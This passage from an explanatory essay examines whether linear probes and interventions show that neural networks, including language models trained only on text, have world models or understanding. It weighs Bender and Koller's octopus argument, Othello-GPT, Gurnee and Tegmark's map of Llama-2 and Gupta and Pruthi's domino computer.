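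$$\vec{F} \approx \frac{\vec{r}_{t+1} - 2\vec{r}_t + \vec{r}_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2},$$

which is a weighted sum of three positions. The network receives two of them and has to output the third. In the example, with Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2, the planet's horizontal coordinate is 0.9802, then 1, then 0.9802, so the formula gives −0.99, while the true value is −1. A layer that kept all three positions in linear form would pass a rough test for force even if the network had looked up the next position in an enormous table. The approximation is poor when a planet passes quickly by the sun, so it probably doesn't account for the whole score.

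The dataset also limits what either network could have learned about causes. The sun's mass never varied, so the force was always the same function of position. If the sun's mass doubled, the force in the example would double to −2, but neither network had data from which to learn this.

### Computing with forces

Liu and colleagues used only linear probes. They report no interventions on the activations and no tests of transfer to new tasks. They describe the advantage of a Newtonian model in unfamiliar situations as speculation.

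A useful test would be to give a planet a sudden push. Once the short-context network had received two positions from the new orbit, it would probably predict correctly, because its input would include nothing from before the push. The long-context network would still have up to 98 positions from the old orbit and might fit the wrong ellipse. If so, the short-context network would be better at predicting the effect of a change, which is what the causal definition requires. But the researchers built in the assumption that only the last two positions matter, and a lookup table with the same context would also pass the test.

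A researcher could test whether the network computes with forces by changing the encoded force and leaving the encoded positions alone. If it does, changing the force from −1 to −2 in the example should move the predicted horizontal coordinate by about $0.2^2 \times (-1) = -0.04$, from 0.98 to 0.94. The edit would have to come before the layer where the network computes the next position. In a later layer, the direction that encodes force may partly overlap with the one that encodes the prediction, so moving along it could change the output even if the network had never used the force.

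Ziming Liu had already worked on a similar test for a simpler system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. The networks could have used any of three numerical methods. The matrix exponential is exact, and for a spring with frequency $\omega$ it gives the next position as

$$x_{n+1} = x_n\cos(\omega\Delta t) + \frac{v_n}{\omega}\sin(\omega\Delta t).$$

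The other two methods, linear multistep and Taylor expansion, are approximations that work for short time steps. Each method has its own intermediate quantity, which the researchers tried to decode. They also tried to predict the activations from each quantity, then replaced the real activations with these predictions to see whether the network still worked.

| Method | Best R² for decoding its quantity | Best R² for predicting activations from it | Networks that still beat guessing |
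|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | 0.66 | 0.42 | 11 of 25 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.67 | 0.53 | 11 of 25 |
| Matrix exponential | 0.84 | 0.78 | 18 of 25 |

Probes alone would have given some support to all three methods. The replacements gave clearer evidence for the matrix exponential, with errors about ten times smaller than for the other two methods. Kantamneni and colleagues then generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and found that the other two quantities could be decoded from these about as well as from the real networks' activations. Those two quantities are probably by-products, since all three depend on the same frequency and time step. When the researchers added friction to the spring, the evidence for every method was much weaker.

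Interventions on physical quantities also work in much larger networks. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes experiments on three video generators that had produced clips of a ball rolling left. In all three, pushing the activations along a probe's direction for "right" could make the ball roll right instead. The generators therefore use the direction of motion that the probe found. A researcher could test whether they also capture what makes a ball change direction by putting a wall in its path and checking whether the ball bounces back.

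## How did decodability enter the argument about whether language models understand?

Researchers brought probe results into this argument to answer the claim that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. Probe results and interventions together refute one strong version of that claim, that such a system has no model of the world. They don't show that language models understand language, because that also depends on what "world model" and "understand" mean.

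### An octopus on the line

When Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, took up the question, papers often described models such as BERT as "understanding" language. Bender and Koller wanted to separate form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they defined as a relation between forms and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I.$$

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M$ between the set of expressions, $E$, and the set of things people intend to communicate, $I$. $M$ contains the pair $(e, i)$ whenever people can use $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding an expression means working out $i$ from $e$. A body of text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that no amount of it is enough to learn the relation.

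Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can plausibly reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. But when A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

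Bender and Koller's argument is partly a prediction that an octopus that hasn't learned what words mean would eventually reveal this in its replies, because people keep having new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many responses. The rest of the argument is about what meaning is, and the octopus wouldn't refute that part by giving good advice about bears. They also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. If these programs ever became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they wrote, this would suggest that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

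Bender and Koller also anticipated the reply that decodability is evidence of understanding. Earlier studies had recovered grammatical structure and similarities in meaning from the vectors inside networks. Bender and Koller accepted those findings but considered similarity only a weak reflection of meaning. The octopus in their thought experiment might notice that "coconut" and "mango" appear in similar messages and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

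### Parrots, and a divided field

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its best-known slogan when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described it as a system that uses probabilities to stitch together sequences of words from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". In their view, its text seems coherent because readers automatically look for a writer's intention. They also wrote that the text isn't grounded in "any model of the world", and couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

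In a survey conducted in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 327 active researchers, 51% of those who took a side agreed. If the model could also learn from images and other data, 67% agreed.

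The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and respondents were told to use whatever definition they thought the field should use, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word means. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. If members outside the United States shared the views of the respondents from outside it, weighting the responses to match the association's membership would lower overall agreement to about 46%.

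Only 36% of respondents thought that tests using text alone could measure understanding. Some therefore seem to have believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that its answers couldn't prove it. Evidence from inside the model would be especially valuable to anyone with that view.

### From a game board to a world map

Experimenters can test the claim that a text-trained system has no model of the world. If A and B played Othello over the cable, the octopus would receive only the names of the squares. Othello-GPT had the same kind of input, yet it developed an internal record of the board and used it to choose moves. It isn't a model of human language, but its training data, like a language model's, didn't include sharing thoughts with a listener. A system trained only on form can therefore have and use a structure-preserving model of what the form describes.

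This result is less of a threat to Bender and Koller's own argument. The octopus in their thought experiment could track the whole board without knowing that the players use discs rather than shells, or that they are playing a game. It doesn't need to know either to choose legal moves, because the rules concern only structure. Such knowledge matters more in a conversation about coconuts, where the words refer to physical objects.

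In *Does AI Understand the World?*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) drew a bolder conclusion from the same experiment. He wrote that the network had built a world model and so wasn't a stochastic parrot, and that he had little doubt that language models trained on human text build world models too. In a passage that Gupta and Pruthi quote, he wrote that he felt comfortable saying language models understand the world to some extent, though he acknowledged that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding.

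In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark released the first version of their paper on space and time in Llama-2. They presented two hypotheses: language models learn either "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a coherent model of the process that generates the data. They cited Bender and Koller for the view that language models trained only on text lack such a model or any "understanding" of that process. They ended the abstract by saying that their evidence supported "literal world models". In the later version, they claim only that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

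Their posts on social media were less cautious still. Gurnee announced "a literal map of the world" inside Llama-2, in a thread reproduced in New Savanna's *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023). Tegmark wrote that language models "aren't mere stochastic parrots", according to the forum user zogwarg's transcription. In two replies included in the same transcription, Bender wrote that being able to overlay something on a map doesn't make it a world model, and that this wasn't what "world model" meant in discussions of language understanding. She was more struck by how little data there was from the Global South.

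Others objected that the finding was old. One reply to Gurnee pointed out that self-organising maps, a much older kind of neural network, had long produced similar pictures. In his newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, the NLP researcher Ruder called the result "pretty cool" but not very surprising, since word2vec and other early methods had also captured geographic relations. He recommended drawing baselines from earlier work. Barenholtz did much of this in a comparison with static word embeddings published in 2026.

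### Cities in the Atlantic

In *Muddles about Models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He argued that nobody needs a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas. He also pointed out that the published map placed dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake no sensible person would make.

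The misplaced cities are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are the probe's predictions. A probe that has to fit the whole world with one set of weights can misplace a city even if the network encodes its position well in some other form. Marcus also credits his colleague Ernest Davis with the objection that the model treats longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180 degrees and doesn't represent that the scale wraps round. This objection is weaker than it seems for a similar reason. Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale for their labels, so the probe would have used it even if the network had represented the globe perfectly.

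Davis also proposed testing whether the model uses the map by asking it for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the ocean and a city that the probe places correctly. If the probe put Boston 1,000 km too far east, for example, and the model calculated distances from that position, it should underestimate the distance from Boston to Lisbon and overestimate the distance to Chicago. Davis was willing to bet "very long odds" that the model doesn't work this way.

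This is a good test, but correct answers would be ambiguous. They would show that the model doesn't calculate distances from the position the probe reads, but it might still use a more accurate map that the probe reads badly. An intervention could help settle this. Later interventions on dates and places gave some evidence that models use such representations, though not that they perform the calculation Davis had in mind.

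Marcus's broader standard is that a model must support reliable inferences about new questions, as a map does for navigation. Some of his examples were errors made by 2023 systems, such as illegal chess moves. Such evidence goes out of date quickly, but his standard doesn't depend on it.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument from probes to understanding has five premises:

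1. A linear probe can recover facts about the world, such as where cities are, from the activations of a model trained only on text.
2. If a probe can do this, the model itself represents those facts.
3. A model that represents such facts has a world model.
4. A model with a world model does more than predict text from superficial statistics.
5. A system that does more than this understands what the text is about.

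It would follow that the model understands at least some of what it processes. Gurnee and Tegmark go as far as the fourth premise in the first version of their paper, while Ng also comes close to accepting the fifth in a letter.

The first premise is true, as long as "recover" allows for large errors. Bender and Koller can accept it, since they never denied that activations contain traces of meaning.

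The second premise is false as a general rule, because a probe can succeed even on a random network. Baselines and interventions can support it in particular cases, as they do for Othello-GPT. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, describes a further difficulty for ordinary language, which is whether a text-trained model's internal states represent anything outside patterns in language. Williams's distinction between the tasks of predicting text and giving correct answers is one way to approach this problem.

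The third premise is true under the structure-preserving definition if the representation includes the relations between the cities. It is false under the other two definitions, because coordinates alone aren't enough to predict what happens next or what a change would cause. But the fifth premise is most plausible for the stronger kinds of world model. For example, the models that *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes as key to human understanding are both causal and predictive. An argument that uses the weak sense in the third premise and a strong sense in the fifth isn't valid. Bender's complaint about the meaning of "world model" seems to be a short version of this objection.

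Even the strongest world model might not be enough for understanding as Bender and Koller define it, because the listener also has to work out what the speaker wants. In one of their examples, a photographer asks somebody to "do a Napoleon for the camera". A perfect model of French history and geography wouldn't be enough for the listener to realise that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

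### Matching words to things

Søgaard, who had helped to probe early language models for the locations of cities, argued in 2023 that decodable structure answers the octopus argument. He agreed with Bender and Koller that a system has to connect words to the world to know what they refer to, but denied that it needs awareness or social interaction. He thought the catapult and bear examples test experience more than understanding, since many English speakers couldn't give good advice about either situation. He also pointed out that the octopus lives through the same storms and winters as A and B, so it could learn the words for them by noticing when those words appear in messages.

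Søgaard's main argument concerns a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a system receives large collections of text and photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. Bender and Koller thought the system couldn't learn to answer questions about the pictures. Søgaard replied that if words and images have the same internal structure, the system could match them by structure alone.

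For example, three towns might lie along a road, with 1 km between the first two and 2 km between the last two, so the three distances are 1, 2 and 3 km. A language model has three vectors whose distances are in the same proportions, but nobody has said which vector goes with which town. Only one of the six possible pairings matches all the proportions. If the gaps between the towns were equal, two pairings would fit, because the road would look the same from either end. For four seasons spaced evenly around a circle, 8 of the 24 pairings would fit, and the distances wouldn't show which vector stands for summer and which for winter.

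This is more than the trivial match Newman described, because the relation, distance, is fixed in advance. Matching by structure also doesn't require pairing names with true locations. To fit an ordinary probe for latitude, a researcher supplies thousands of such pairs, which are just the kind of information the octopus lacked, so ordinary probes are a weaker reply to that thought experiment.

Søgaard's own experiment, however, did use paired images and words. He fitted a linear map from an image model's vectors to a language model's on a sample of these pairs, then tested it on new ones. The correct word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates 68% of the time, compared with about 0.13% by chance. Larger language models matched the images better, and Søgaard expected that matching would eventually work without any pairs.

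The result shows that text and images share a lot of structure. Matching them without paired examples is harder, because small errors in the distances can make a wrong pairing look best. The modest match between BERT's colour words and human colour perception, for instance, may well be too loose for this.

Even perfect matching requires something to match the word vectors with. The system in the second thought experiment has photographs, but the octopus has never seen the islands. Its word vectors might still be structured so that, if it saw a coconut, it could quickly work out the word for it. Søgaard thinks this structure fixes at least part of what words refer to, while Bender and Koller would probably call it a useful reflection of meaning that isn't yet meaning. Both sides can accept the same experiments and still disagree, as they already do about translation without examples, which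 Søgaard cites as evidence that semantics can emerge from text.

### Is prediction the opposite of understanding?

Word2vec's rough map of the world suggests that superficial statistics and world models can be compatible, contrary to the fourth premise. Prediction and world models can be compatible too, because, as Andreas suggested, modeling what a text is about can be the best way to predict it.

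Suppose the training text contains bank statements with whole-number balances below 10,000, each a single token, and one statement lists a balance of 240, a withdrawal of 65 and a new balance of 175. The usual training loss for a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that has learned only the range of possible balances gives 175 a probability of 1/10,000, so its loss is about 9.2. A model that subtracts can bring the loss close to zero. Memorising the answers would be very inefficient, because there are about 50 million possible combinations of a balance and a smaller withdrawal. Training for prediction therefore favours a model that keeps track of the balance.

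Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a much broader claim of this kind. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes him as saying that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that learns to predict it learns about the people and things behind it. Bender and Koller use the same metaphor to argue the opposite, describing the messages on the cable as a projection from which the octopus can't reconstruct what A and B want to communicate. The metaphor doesn't settle whether text contains enough information to recover what lies behind it, because a single shadow doesn't determine an object's shape, but many shadows from different angles often do.

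The bank example also doesn't show that real models learn what would help them most. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes gave nearly perfect directions without a coherent map, because lacking one rarely led to errors on their training journeys. Bender and Koller could also reply that subtraction relates numerals to other numerals and doesn't show that the model knows what money is.

"Merely predicts text" is also an incomplete description of how developers train current systems. The Llama-2 models in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments were base models, trained only to predict the next token. Most current assistants also go through reinforcement learning, from human ratings and often from tasks with checkable answers, and many learn from images.

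Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained purely on form. In one example, they imagined a model that learns from a huge collection of Java programs but never observes what any program does when it runs. They argued that it couldn't learn to execute code, but conceded that tests included with the code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, would supply part of the missing information. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks supplies this kind of information directly, because a computer runs the model's code and the result affects the training. Since such a system isn't trained on form alone, its success doesn't refute their argument, which also can't be used to show that the system lacks understanding.

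By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, with a counterexample. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Results like this shift the debate about understanding from what models can do to how they do it.

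### The domino computer

Gupta and Pruthi challenge the fifth premise. They argue that human-level understanding doesn't consist of having a world model, which they define as tracking objects, their states and the rules for how the states change. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

Their main example comes from Douglas Hofstadter. Someone arranges dominoes so that falling chains carry signals, and each domino stands up again after a short delay. Enough of these dominoes can form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, the operator lines up 641 dominoes at the input. Dominoes then fall along one path if the network finds a divisor and along another if it finds none.

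Suppose an observer asks why a certain domino on the "divisor" path never falls. Using a model that tracks every domino, someone could correctly answer that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs. Gupta and Pruthi argue that this answer misses the explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

The example is stronger than it first appears, because a model that tracks the dominoes could meet all three definitions of a world model. It preserves their arrangement, predicts what they will do, and gives the right answer if someone adds a domino to make 642. A linear probe wouldn't help distinguish this model from a system that understands. Dominoes on the "prime" path fall only when the number is prime, so whether one of them ever falls is a perfect linear readout of whether the number is prime, yet nobody would conclude that the domino understands prime numbers.

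Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Many mathematicians can easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares but struggle to understand it. In physics, someone could picture electrons jumping between the fixed orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the orbits to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies.

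They anticipate the reply that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". They answer that if any concept can be a state, the theory can't fail, since its defenders can always add whatever is missing. The theory would then explain understanding only by including it in the states.

That answer works against the general claim that understanding is having *some* suitable world model. This claim is empty in much the same way as the claim that two things share *some* structure. The answer works less well against a specific hypothesis, such as that a network represents whether a number is prime. A researcher could test a probe on new numbers, then change the representation to see whether the network's answers about factors change too. The hypothesis could easily be false. Even if it were true, it would show only that the network uses one relevant concept, whereas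 Poincaré's readers wanted to know how the ideas in a proof fit together.

Li and colleagues, who proposed the formal definition based on simple readouts, largely leave understanding aside. They describe heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about, and they offer criteria that experimenters can check instead. They think what often matters most is whether a system's good performance could carry over to inputs unlike those in its tests. Experimenters could test a language model's map this way by asking the model for distances between pairs of towns that no text has compared. Marcus and Tegmark could agree on how to score the answers without agreeing on what it takes to understand the word "town".
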